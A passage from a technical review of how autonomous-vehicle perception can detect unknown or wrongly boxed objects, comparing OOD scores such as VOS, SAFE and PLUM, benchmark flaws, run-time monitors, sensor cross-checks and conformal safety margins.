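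FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where recall is 95 per cent. An FPR95 of 20 means that the software accepts 95 per cent of the known boxes but also accepts 20 per cent of the unknown ones. It wrongly flags the remaining 5 per cent of the known boxes as unknown.

A detector with a good FPR95 can still give a vehicle mostly false alarms. Suppose one box in 1,000 covers an unknown object and the FPR95 is 20 per cent. Among 100,000 boxes, the software flags 80 of the 100 that cover unknown objects, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 that cover known ones. Only 1.6 per cent of the flags are correct, so the planner can't brake hard for every flag.

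### Training without real unknown objects

Developers can't collect examples of everything a car might meet, so several methods train detectors on substitutes. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), published in 2022, creates these substitutes in feature space. According to *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026), VOS fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class and samples artificial outliers from the sparse outer regions. The detector's classifier then trains on them. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a method that leaves the detector unchanged, reports a test with PASCAL VOC as the known data and COCO as the unknown data. In that test, VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7, compared with 83.7 for the energy score on an ordinary detector.

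SAFE trains a small additional network on features from four layers of the detector's backbone. Each of these layers combines a residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, with batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages stored from the training data. Residual connections help preserve differences between images, and batch normalisation tends to produce abnormally large values when new data don't match the stored averages. To train the network, Wilson and colleagues slightly altered the pixels of ordinary images to increase the detector's error. The network learned to distinguish the features of objects in the original images from those of the same objects in the altered ones, without training on any unknown objects.

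With PASCAL VOC as the known data and OpenImages, another large photo collection, as the unknown data, SAFE had an FPR95 of 20, compared with 51 for VOS. But with COCO as the unknown data, its AUROC was only 80.3, well below that of VOS. The evidence for the choice of layers is also mixed. The four layers had a higher AUROC than all 60 convolutional layers together on OpenImages (92.3 vs. 89.9), but a slightly lower one on COCO (80.3 vs. 81.3).

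Ilyas and colleagues put the outliers into the image itself. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene, then used an image generator to paint objects from its list of 90 into 10,702 street images. They checked the results with Grounding DINO because the generator sometimes failed to produce what the prompt specified. In 1,307 cases, it had replaced a car with another car, which would have taught a detector that some cars are unknown objects. They then trained their detector with "unknown" as an additional class, so it learned to draw boxes around unknown objects as well as to label them.

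They compared this detector with VOS and with an ordinary detector whose boxes all counted as "unknown", whatever their label. The test images showed real objects on or near roads.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Ordinary detector: found / false boxes | VOS: found / false boxes | Painted outliers: found / false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 16 / 17 | 474 / 471 |
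| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 291 / 2,359 | 419 / 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 334 / 921 | 1,245 / 2,565 |

VOS found only 2.9 per cent of the objects in RoadObstacle, while the detector trained on painted outliers found 85.2 per cent. VOS changes how the detector classifies a box but doesn't train it to draw boxes around new kinds of objects. The detector trained on painted outliers still produced about one false box for every object it found in RoadObstacle, and about two in LostAndFound. Its average score for known classes also fell from 40.8 to 38.8, and its score for bicycles from 35.8 to 32.3.

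Of the 90 kinds of painted object, 20 also occur in the test sets. When Ilyas and colleagues removed these 20 from training, the score of a ResNet-50 detector fell by at most 1.5 points, so the detector had learnt to do more than recognise the specific kinds of unusual object it was trained on.

Large pretrained models can already recognise many more objects than a driving dataset contains. Without any special training, Grounding DINO reached an average precision of 48.3 on RoadObstacle, 19.5 on RoadAnomaly and 26.4 on LostAndFound. Training it on the painted outliers raised these to 54.3, 29.3 and 29.2. But an open-vocabulary detector needs a name for what it should find, and nobody can name an unknown object in advance. Even the choice of a general word affects the scores. Calling the additional class "anomaly" instead of "OOD" raised the trained model's score on RoadAnomaly from 21.4 to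 26.9 but lowered it on LostAndFound from 27.4 to 25.7.

### PLUM, step by step

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) introduced PLUM, a distance score that needs neither outliers nor another trained network. The paper treats each box as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the box covers an object of a known class, and it is rejected only if the evidence against it is strong.

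PLUM starts with the output of the last stage of the detector's backbone, which for a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features at each grid position. It samples these features on a 7 × 7 grid inside the box, averages the 49 samples and scales the resulting vector to length 1.

To learn what known objects look like, PLUM runs the detector on its own training images. It uses half of the images to calculate the average features of each class and the way features vary around those averages. A new box gets the score

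s = −(squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average)

so a familiar-looking box scores close to zero and a strange one has a large negative score.

These scores aren't comparable across all boxes. The features of a small or cut-off horse are often further from the average, even though it is still a horse. PLUM therefore sorts boxes into eight groups, using four size classes and whether the box touches the edge of the image. The size classes are divided at 112, 224 and 448 pixels, where size is the square root of width times height in the resized image. Within each group, PLUM also uses a quarter of the training images to remove any remaining trend with size.

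The boxes from the last quarter of the images serve as references. If the new box's group contains n of them, its rank is

u = (1 + number of reference boxes with the same or a lower score) / (n + 1)

Suppose a group has 999 reference boxes and only one scores as low as the new box. The new box is counted too, so its rank is 2/1,000, or 0.002. PLUM gave this rank to a giraffe that the detector had labelled a horse with a confidence of 0.96. A real horse ranked at 0.92. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the software would flag the giraffe and accept the horse. PLUM doesn't always catch such look-alikes, and it accepted one zebra as a horse.

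Lee and colleagues illustrate the benefit of grouping with an artificial example. Known small boxes have an average distance of 10, known large boxes have an average of 0, and unknown boxes in each group are on average 2 further away. A single threshold of 11.28 keeps 95 per cent of all known boxes, but it rejects 10 per cent of the known small boxes and detects none of the unknown large ones, whose average distance is 2. Comparing boxes within their own group raises the AUROC from 71 to 92.

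The choice of layer matters as much as the grouping. Lee and colleagues argue that the layers after the backbone serve only to find and separate the known classes, so they can discard whatever makes an unknown object different. On PASCAL VOC, the grouped distance had an AUROC of 93.0 at the last backbone stage but only 65.0 just before the final classification.

The table gives their AUROC results, with each pair of columns showing COCO and OpenImages as the unknown data.

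| Score | BDD100K known: COCO | BDD100K known: OpenImages | PASCAL VOC known: COCO | PASCAL VOC known: OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 75.9 | 77.1 | 83.2 | 81.4 |
| Energy | 77.5 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance, late layer | 88.1 | 87.1 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| VOS | 86.5 | 88.7 | 89.6 | 85.7 |
| SAFE | 92.0 | 95.3 | 78.6 | 90.7 |
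| PLUM | 95.1 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 94.5 |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column, although the comparison excludes methods that use large external models. Its lead is smaller at the threshold a vehicle might use. With BDD100K as the known data, its FPR95 was 24.4 for COCO and 13.9 for OpenImages, close to SAFE's 23.9 and 14.0.

### What the false-alarm guarantee covers

Ranking a score against held-out examples is a form of conformal prediction, which gives PLUM a guarantee that the other scores lack. Suppose a group has 99 reference boxes and the new box covers a known object. If the new score is exchangeable with the reference scores, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely, it has the same chance of taking any of the 100 places. The chance that it is among the lowest five is 5 per cent. For any chosen level α, this gives

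P(u ≤ α, if the box covers a known object in group g) ≤ α

in every group. The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. If PLUM ranked random numbers, it would still raise false alarms for at most 5 per cent of known boxes at a level of 0.05, but it would also miss about 95 per cent of the unknown ones. The guarantee limits only the false alarms.

Exchangeability is a strict condition that PLUM doesn't fully meet, even in the laboratory. Its reference boxes come from the detector's training images, where objects may look more familiar to the network than new ones do. Boxes from the same image also share its light and scenery, so they aren't independent. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of this on new images from BDD100K. At a level of 5 per cent, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6 to 5.8 per cent across the eight groups, compared with 0 to 36.6 per cent without the grouping.

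They also derive a bound that doesn't require exchangeability. It adds a correction, δ, which measures how much more often new known boxes receive low scores than reference boxes. On new images, δ was at most 5.2 percentage points for PLUM and between 21 and 49 points without the grouping. But these images came from the same datasets as the training images. Pedestrians may score much lower in fog or with a different camera, so a developer would have to measure δ again with labelled images from those conditions.

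PLUM also can't flag unusual boxes when their group has too few reference boxes. For the largest boxes away from the image edge, it had only 68 reference boxes from BDD100K. The lowest possible rank in that group is 1/69, or 1.4 per cent, so at a level of 1 per cent PLUM can't flag any box there, whatever it contains.

The guarantee also applies to each box separately. If a street image contains 20 known objects, a level of 5 per cent allows one false alarm per image on average. Lee and colleagues suggest combining the evidence over all boxes in an image or over successive images, but they haven't tested this.

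### Problems with the benchmark

All the AUROC and FPR95 figures above come from a benchmark introduced with VOS. The benchmark counts every box in a PASCAL VOC or BDD100K test image as known, and every box in selected COCO and OpenImages photographs as unknown. This labelling is valid only if the selected photographs contain no known objects.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) inspected the photographs for *FindMeIfYouCan* and found people or parts of people in 106 of them and dining tables in 142. Both are known classes in PASCAL VOC. Many of the tables had been missed because the labels listed only the plates, cutlery or food on them. If a detector correctly boxes a person in such a photograph and the OOD score correctly accepts the box as a known object, the benchmark counts the detection as an error. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by He, Wu and colleagues that counted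 known objects in the unknown sets.

A more serious problem is that the known and unknown images come from different collections. BDD100K images are taken from cars, while COCO and OpenImages contain all kinds of photographs. A score could separate them by style or scenery, regardless of the object. To test this, Lee and colleagues placed boxes on empty background in both kinds of image, where a score that depends only on objects should have an AUROC of 50. SAFE's AUROC differed from 50 by up to 44 points, out of a possible 50. PLUM's stayed within 6 points in three of the four pairings but reached 73.5 with PASCAL VOC and OpenImages, so part of its result there also comes from the images rather than the objects.

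In another check, both the known and the unknown objects came from COCO. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points, which would leave it close to guessing, while PLUM's changed by only 0.6. Much of SAFE's apparent skill probably came from telling the image collections apart, which changes how its earlier comparison with VOS should be read.

The evidence about VOS is contradictory. According to Lee and colleagues, Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi found that its advantage largely disappears when known and unknown objects both come from COCO. But in Lee and colleagues' own check, VOS changed by only 0.1 points and the ordinary energy score by 1.2, so VOS kept its lead. Montoya and colleagues found VOS ahead of the energy score by about 3 to 7 points after removing the hidden known objects, although their known and unknown images still came from different collections. Differences in the detectors, classes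 or training may explain the disagreement. An advantage that depends on such details is weak evidence that VOS would help on the road.

The position of a box can also indicate whether its object is unknown. When Lee and colleagues used Deformable DETR on BDD100K, only 2.7 per cent of the boxes on known objects touched the edge of the image, compared with about a third of those on unknown objects. A score based only on edge contact would therefore have done better than chance. PLUM removes this advantage by comparing edge boxes only with each other, and its AUROC fell from 95.8 to 94.4. The lower figure is probably the fairer measure of how well it recognises unknown objects.

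Finally, the benchmark does not count objects that the detector fails to box. Montoya and colleagues found that a detector trained on BDD100K returned no boxes in 59 per cent of the OpenImages photographs and 45 per cent of the COCO ones. AUROC and FPR95 describe only the boxes in the remaining images, and those boxes may not cover the unknown object. In one photograph, the detector missed several camels and reported a car. Flagging the false car improves the AUROC, even though the camels remain undetected. PLUM's best result, 97.5, comes from pairing BDD100K with OpenImages, where images without boxes are most common.

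Montoya and colleagues counted the ignored objects by comparing the detector's boxes with hand-drawn ones. On average, the methods found and correctly flagged about 14 per cent of unknown objects similar to a known class, such as zebras for a detector that knows horses. For a detector trained on BDD100K, the figure was about 3 per cent with confidence or energy scores and 9 per cent with feature-based scores. The detector also mistook similar unknown objects for a known class more often than dissimilar ones. An unknown object on the road is therefore more likely to go unnoticed if it looks nothing like a car or a person, and more likely to be mislabelled if it resembles one.

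*Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception* (Bunel, Guériau and colleagues, 2024) explains why a two-stage detector misses unknown objects. During training, the first stage learns to treat everything without a label as background, so it rarely proposes a box for an unknown object. If it does, the second stage can still classify the box as background and discard it. In both cases, the software has no box left to score afterwards.

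### Which forms of target confusion remain visible

Even a perfect OOD score would show only whether a box covers an object of a known class, not whether that object is the one the car should react to. The table shows how this limit affects each form of target confusion in the bus scene.

| Form | In the bus scene | Likely OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The man has no box | None, because there is nothing to score |
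| Substitution by a familiar object | The "person" box is on the photograph | Probably normal |
| Substitution by an unknown object | The "person" box is on a kangaroo | Often low |
| Displacement, slight | The box covers only part of the man | Probably normal |
| Displacement, complete | The "person" box is on the bus door | Possibly low |
| Identity switch | The man's track continues on another person | Normal |
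| Wrong governing object | The car reacts to the wrong one of two correct boxes | Normal |

A wrong box is easiest to detect when it covers something that resembles no known class. A photograph of a person shares most of its features with a real person, so its distance from the class average is probably small. The backbone's features also contain some of the surrounding bus, which might lower the rank a little, but none of these studies tested printed people. An adversarial patch has an unusual pattern that might produce a low score, but an attacker who knows how the score is calculated could optimise the patch to look normal as well.

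Bunel and colleagues developed another score that may help more with the photograph. For each box, their detector estimates how much of a strip around the lower edge is road, pavement or other ground. The strip would show pavement below the man but the side of the bus below the photograph. The score relies on context, which can also mislead a detector when it classifies objects. Their detector applies the score only to boxes it hasn't assigned to a known class, so it wouldn't check the photograph labelled "person". Extending the check to known classes seems worthwhile, though it could also reject a pedestrian whose feet are hidden behind a parked car.

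Lee and colleagues designed PLUM to tolerate small errors in box position. When they shifted boxes to an average IoU of 0.64 with the originals, its AUROC fell by at most 0.6 points. This tolerance helps to recognise objects in badly placed boxes, but it also makes PLUM unlikely to detect that a box is badly placed. A "person" box on the bus door should look less normal to PLUM, since it contains no person. The benchmark counts every box in a known image as known, including false ones, so it can't measure how often PLUM would flag such a box.

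The score can cause target confusion if the software discards every flagged box. Suppose the man is half hidden by fog and ranks at 0.03, while the sharp photograph ranks at 0.60. At a cut-off of 0.05, the software deletes the correct box and keeps the wrong one. Keeping flagged boxes as possible obstacles of unknown type would be safer. The software would then retain the man's box, though the car might brake unnecessarily for some of the others.

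Knowing that an object is unknown also doesn't show whether it matters. An unfamiliar sculpture in a front garden poses no danger, unlike an ordinary car stopped across the lane. In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a detector in simulation to label objects as harmful or harmless instead of naming them. An object counts as harmful if enough of its base lies in a zone ahead of the car. The zone follows the steering angle and extends for the distance the car travels in two seconds plus a minimum safe distance, which at 40 km/h is about 22 metres plus that minimum.

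This approach would correctly treat the kangaroo on the road as harmful, whatever it resembles. But the zone is only about as wide as a lane, and the label depends on where an object is now. The man at the kerb would count as harmless until he stepped into the road. To detect the danger earlier, the software would have to identify him as a person and track his movement over several images.

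## Can a vehicle notice while driving that it has the wrong object?

A car on the road has no hand-drawn boxes to compare with its own. A run-time monitor, which is separate software that checks the detector during driving, therefore has to rely on indirect signs of an error. OOD scores are based on such signs inside a single box, where a photograph of a person probably looks normal. Other monitors check which pixels the network used, how accurate the detector currently seems, how an object moves over time, or what a different sensor detects.

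### Which pixels influenced the output

A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on a network's output. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) used these maps to predict when a simulated car would leave the road. The car's network turned each camera image directly into a steering angle, without an object detector, and the map recorded how much the angle would change if a pixel changed slightly. *ThirdEye* calls these attention maps, but they are not the attention weights of a transformer.

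The monitor reduces each map to a single number in one of three ways. It can average the pixel values, average their changes since the previous image, or measure how badly a second network, trained on maps from normal driving, reconstructs the map. It takes the highest number in each second and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold, set so that only 5 per cent of seconds of normal driving should trigger an alarm.

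The test covered 349 failures. About two-thirds came from faults that an automatic tool had built into the steering network, and the rest from bad weather or darkness. The monitor had to raise an alarm one to three seconds before each failure.

| What the monitor scores | Failures predicted | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the saliency map | 89% | 55% |
| Change in the saliency map | 99% | 44% |
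| Reconstruction of the saliency map | 96% | 44% |
| Reconstruction of the camera image (SelfOracle, an earlier monitor) | 86% | 31% |

The version that predicted the most failures also raised more false alarms than correct ones. Failures were frequent in these simulations but are rare on real roads, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false there.

The first two scores may also miss target confusion. Suppose a map has 100 pixels, with a value of 1 for the four pixels on the man at the kerb and 0 for the rest. In the next image, the four high values are on the photograph instead. The average is 0.04 both times, and the average change is zero because the study's formula adds up increases and decreases, which cancel out. The software may use absolute values instead, since the study describes all its scores as positive. The reconstruction score depends on where the high values are,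 but it would detect the switch only if normal driving rarely produced high values in that part of the image.

*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes a monitor that recognises unfamiliar surroundings by reconstructing saliency maps. Chen and colleagues trained it on drives in Mountain View, California, and tested it on 500 new images from those drives and 500 from a model car on an indoor track. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between a map and its reconstruction averaged about 0.7 for the road and almost 0 for the track. The monitor flagged every indoor image, but an indoor track is an easy case. It separated noisy road images from clean ones less clearly, because features such as lane markings were still visible. Chen and colleagues state that they don't try to determine whether the network's output is correct.

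*DiL* (Giloni, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) compares an object detector's boxes with a saliency map of where the network found signs of any object. The two largely matched in ordinary images, but not when an object was partly hidden, unfamiliar or carrying an adversarial patch. The patches, which made objects disappear from the output, usually drew the map's high values towards themselves in one-stage detectors and away from themselves in the others. A monitor that only looks for a suspiciously salient region would miss the second pattern.

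This comparison could reveal an omission if the map still highlights the man although he has no box. A substitution is harder to detect because the map and the box match if the network responds strongly to the photograph and puts a box on it.

### Does a saliency map have to be accurate?

One objection to these monitors is that a saliency map can look plausible without reflecting how the network reached its output. A map that highlights a pedestrian's outline may just follow the strong edges in the image. Which pixels the detector appears to have used also depends on the saliency method. When Giloni and colleagues applied four methods to the same kinds of image, one produced maps that fitted the objects well, one highlighted areas beyond them, and two concentrated on their centres.

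However, a monitor only needs a number that changes when a failure is likely, not an explanation of the output. Giloni and colleagues chose the method that best separated normal from abnormal scenes, which is a sensible criterion even if the method's maps are inaccurate. *GAIA* reports that methods of this kind have trouble assigning importance to the parts of unfamiliar images, and it uses the resulting abnormal patterns as a sign that an image is out of distribution.

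There is also some evidence that the maps depend on what the network has learned. Chen and colleagues trained one network on real steering angles and another on random ones. The first network's map highlighted features such as the edge of the road, and the second's did not. They show this for only one image, so the check is preliminary.

The reply works for a general warning that the car may be about to fail. It is weaker for target confusion, where the monitor would ideally identify the object that caused the response. High values on the photograph don't prove that the photograph made the car brake. Investigators could test this after an incident by removing the photograph and rerunning the detector, but there may not be time to do this while driving.

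### Estimating the detector's current accuracy

The detector's internal features can also indicate how well it is performing. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained a second network to predict the detector's mAP over ten successive images from these features. The prediction falls into one of five ranges, each 0.2 wide, and anything below 0.4 is considered critical. They used ten images because a negligible change in viewpoint can change mAP a lot from one image to the next, so checking each image separately would raise unnecessary alarms.

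Each test used one driving dataset to train the detector, a second to train the monitor, and a third for evaluation. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the monitor recognised 88 to 95 per cent of the critical sequences, while two simpler monitors recognised at most 71 per cent. The monitor took about 3 milliseconds on a workstation, compared with 28 for the detector.

The reported figures are not fully consistent. In one test, the detection and false-alarm rates imply an AUROC of at least 90, but the study reports 87.3. This discrepancy doesn't matter much because the lead over the simpler monitors is so large.

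A more serious limitation is that the monitor predicts an average. Suppose 20 people are in view and the detector finds the same 19 in all ten images, with no false boxes. The average precision for persons is then 0.95, so even a perfectly accurate monitor would raise no alarm if the person missed were the man at the kerb. Rahman and colleagues also removed all objects less than 25 pixels wide or high. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and boxes two-fifths as wide as they are high, this excludes a person 1.7 metres tall at distances beyond about 27 metres.

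Qutub, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024), in *Situation Monitor*, look for disagreement inside the detector instead. They duplicate the last layers of a transformer detector, so two branches predict every box. They train the branches to agree on real objects and disagree on everything else. On the road, large differences in position and size between the two branches' boxes indicate an unfamiliar scene.

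After training on KITTI driving scenes, the monitor distinguished them from everyday COCO photographs with an AUROC of 98.3, and after training on BDD100K, the AUROC was 99.6. As with the OOD scores, the monitor may be separating the datasets by style alone, so these figures don't show that it would recognise a wrong box in a street scene.

Qutub and colleagues also designed the monitor not to flag images from other driving datasets, because a good detector should work on new streets and with new cameras. They didn't measure whether their own detector did. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, a different detector trained on KITTI scored 66.0 on that dataset but only 44.8 on BDD100K. A monitor that never flags new streets would not warn of such a drop.

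### Does an object move as its class should?

A person usually moves more slowly than a car and has a taller, narrower bounding box. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, a monitor that uses these differences to check the detector's labels. A small network receives only the sequence of an object's boxes, without the image, and predicts the object's class. If its prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

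In tests on BDD100K, PercepGuard detected up to 99 per cent of attacks that used patches to change an object's label, with false alarms in at most 5 per cent of normal cases. The detection rate dropped to 85.6 per cent when attackers knew about the monitor and changed the shape of the boxes as well. Man and colleagues then added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, and the rate rose to 99 per cent in simulation. Speed helps because an object that stays just ahead of a fast-moving car is unlikely to be a pedestrian, however narrow its box. In experiments with a screen or projector on a real vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as about 85 per cent.

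The results are weaker in other groups' tests. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, reports an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars had been mislabelled as pedestrians. F1 combines precision and recall, and a monitor with 78 per cent for both would score about the same. The competing defence scored slightly higher, between 0.812 and 0.834, but its developers designed the test.

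PercepGuard is of little use when the label is right and the box is slightly wrong. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifted objects' boxes to mislead the software that predicts the objects' paths. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes (1 per cent). *FlyTrap* (2025) reports a PercepGuard detection rate of 2.8 per cent against an attack that targeted a camera-based tracker and was designed to evade such checks. Both rates are below the 5 per cent of normal cases that PercepGuard may flag by mistake, so an alarm would be no evidence of either attack.

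Some later monitors check more than the bounding box. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), for example, also examines an object's parts, such as a person's pose. It reports that an attacker who knows about the monitor needs changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on trackers. This makes attacks less practical, but it is not direct evidence about mistakes that happen without an attacker.

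At the bus stop, a motion check would probably flag the photograph only once the bus pulls out, and by then the car may already have reacted to it. If the tracker confuses a walker with a jogger, both tracks still move like people, so a check on class and movement doesn't detect the error.

A motion check also needs a continuous track. In the Tempe crash, an object labelled "vehicle" was crossing the road at walking pace, a mismatch it might have detected. But Uber's software discarded the object's earlier positions whenever the label changed, which left very little movement to check.

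A check can also compare an object with its earlier detections and with the surrounding scene. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives a language model seven successive sets of detections, the first three of which are correct. In one case study, a stop sign then becomes a speed limit sign. In another, the box on the vehicle ahead moves to the next lane, and in a third the vehicle's label changes to "stop sign". The model uses these inconsistencies to avoid a wrong reaction. The second case is close to target confusion, since the car would otherwise treat its own lane as clear. But each case is a single example, and the error appears abruptly after three correct sets of detections. If the detector had boxed the photograph from the start, the model would have no correct history to compare with.

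### When camera, lidar and radar disagree

All the checks above use the detector's own inputs or outputs, but a different sensor can supply new evidence. Lidar measures the distance to surfaces, and radar measures both distance and how fast something is approaching or receding.

If the photograph on the bus were half life-size, a camera that estimates distance from box height would place the woman twice as far away as the lidar places the side of the bus, and the disagreement would reveal the error. With a life-size photograph, the two distances agree, and the software has to rely on shape. The lidar measures a continuous flat surface behind the photograph but a separate, roughly person-sized object where the man is standing. This is good evidence that the woman is a picture, if the man is close enough for the lidar to measure him at several points.

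Using more cameras helps less in this case. *AD$^2$* (2026) proposes a monitor that learns how the views of overlapping cameras normally fit together and how each view changes from moment to moment. An adversarial pattern may disturb one view more than another, but two cameras facing the bus both record the same woman, so their boxes can agree and still be on the wrong object.

Different kinds of sensors can also share a blind spot. A parked van hides a pedestrian from both camera and lidar, and dense smoke or fog weakens both because they depend on light. Smoke and fog affect radar less, but radar provides much less detail about shape. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected something at the woman's position, so a check that an object was there would have passed even though the label was wrong.

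When sensors disagree, the software needs a rule for choosing between them. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, it also brakes for every sensor's false detections. If it waits until two sensors agree, it ignores a pedestrian whom only one has detected. A compromise is to slow down and treat the object as a possible obstacle while the sensors collect more data. The software must also keep the sensors' results separate. If a single network merges camera and lidar features before it draws any boxes, the car has only one list of objects and nothing to compare it with.

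A cross-check could also help when a box moves from one familiar object to another. Suppose the vehicle has tracked the man for two seconds, and his box then jumps to the photograph. Both look like people, so their class doesn't reveal the switch. But the lidar still detects something where the man was standing, and that object no longer has a box.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a related check that compares the objects a lidar system detects with those it expects from earlier movement. In tests, its success rate at detecting fake cars that an attacker had added to the lidar data was 98 per cent, and its recall was 91 per cent. These figures don't show how well the method would do the reverse task of finding a real person whose bounding box has disappeared. A fair test of that task would include cases in which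 the person has walked away, so that the monitor can't succeed by raising an alarm whenever a box disappears.

### Why false alarms are hard to filter out

A monitor that checks 10 images per second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. The 5 per cent rate used by Stocco and colleagues applies to whole seconds and allows 180 an hour. To give one false alarm in ten hours, a monitor that checks every image would need a rate of about 0.0003 per cent. Detection rates measured at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate give little indication of how many errors the monitor would catch at 0.0003 per cent.

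The obvious remedy is to require several alarms in a row. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes such a rule, in which the monitor reports an attack only if successive images all exceed the threshold. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the car would get a false report about every 28 hours.

But successive images are nearly the same, so if low sun or a wet road triggers the monitor in one image, it will probably do so in the next. The table compares independent false alarms with a case where each has a 90 per cent chance, assumed for illustration, of continuing into the next image. In both cases, 1 per cent of all images trigger the monitor, and consecutive images that trigger it count as one alarm.

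| Images required in a row | Alarms per hour, independent | Alarms per hour, 90% continue | Added delay | Distance at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 36 | None | None |
| 3 | 0.04 | 29 | 0.2 s | 2 m |
| 10 | Practically none | 14 | 0.9 s | 10 m |

In the second case, the 360 false results form only 36 series. Most last at least three images, so requiring three in a row removes just a fifth of the series, and requiring ten still leaves a false alarm about every four minutes. In real driving, how often one false result follows another probably varies with the scene, so a developer would have to measure it on long, uninterrupted drives.

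Waiting for several flagged images in a row also makes a monitor miss more real errors. If it detects an error in 95 per cent of images, independently each time, it flags the first three in a row in 86 per cent of cases and the first ten in only 60 per cent. Averaging over time has a similar drawback. When Stocco and colleagues used the average score in each second instead of the highest, their best-performing score predicted 67 per cent of failures, down from 99 per cent, evidently because some of the warning signs were brief.

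*Weighted Average Precision* bases the waiting time before an alarm on how long a tracker keeps an object without a matching box, on the grounds that shorter errors don't delete the track. With the recommended two seconds, a car at 40 km/h would travel 22 metres before the alarm. The reasoning holds for a box that disappears, but not for one that moves to the wrong place. Jia and colleagues needed only two or three misleading images on average to pull a track off its object, so the original error would be too short to trigger the alarm.

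How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the car responds to them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends that developers plan the response before deployment, including the immediate action, an assessment of the alert's impact and the steps to correct the problem. For a weak alarm, the car could slow from 40 to 30 km/h while it collects more evidence. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², this shortens the braking distance from about 9 metres to 5. Hard braking would require stronger evidence, because a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision. Even slowing down would be tiresome at 29 false alarms an hour, since it would happen about every two minutes.

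## Can the error be bounded?

A bound limits in advance how often an error can occur or how large it can become, whereas a monitor reacts to an error that has already happened. A bound therefore helps a developer decide whether a car is safe enough to drive. Four kinds of bound are relevant to target confusion.

| Kind of bound | Statement | Main assumption | Effect of distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
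| Conformal margin | The enlarged box contains the object in, say, 95% of cases | New data resemble the held-out data | The guaranteed percentage falls |
| Robustness certificate | No change of a certain kind can remove the box from this image or move it too far | The change stays within the stated limits | Each proof remains valid, but fewer objects may qualify for one |
| Test without failures | The failure rate is below a limit, with 95% confidence | The trials are independent and represent the conditions of use | The limit doesn't apply to untested conditions |
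| System-level bound | An error in perception rarely leads to harm | The safeguards don't all fail together | One change can weaken several safeguards at once |

### A margin around the box

Conformal prediction, the method behind PLUM's false-alarm guarantee, can also turn a detector's past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a developer has images of 999 pedestrians that were not used in training. For each pedestrian, the developer measures how many pixels the detector's box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole person. For a target error rate of 5 per cent, the developer then expands every new box on each side by the 950th smallest of these measurements.

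As with PLUM's ranks, the error for a new pedestrian from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it exceeds the margin in 5 per cent of cases. A poor detector gets a larger margin. If the margin is 12 pixels on each side, a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high grows to 64 × 124 pixels, about twice the original area.

A missed pedestrian has no box to enlarge. The developer could count each miss as an infinitely large error, but if the detector misses 50 or more of the 999 pedestrians, the 950th smallest error is infinite and no margin is large enough. YOLO11m missed a far larger share, finding only 55 per cent of persons in the clear-weather images of Mahin and colleagues. If the developer leaves out the misses, the guarantee applies only to pedestrians the detector finds.

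*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) excludes objects that the detector misses. It calculates margins for each class separately, but the detector may get the class wrong and therefore use the wrong margin. The first step therefore builds a set of labels that contains the true class with a probability of 99 per cent, and the second uses the largest margin of any class in that set. With a 90 per cent target for the box, the paper calculates a combined guarantee of 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1 per cent. This treats the errors of the two steps as independent, but without that assumption the guarantee would still be 89 per cent.

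The method met its targets on COCO, Cityscapes and BDD100K, with at most four labels per set on average, but its intervals for the box edges were wide. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, the simplest version's intervals averaged 55 pixels per edge and contained all four true edges in 88 per cent of cases, close to the target of 90. An ensemble of five detectors, which is a popular way to estimate uncertainty but offers no guarantee, gave intervals of 12 pixels that contained all four edges in 21 per cent of cases.

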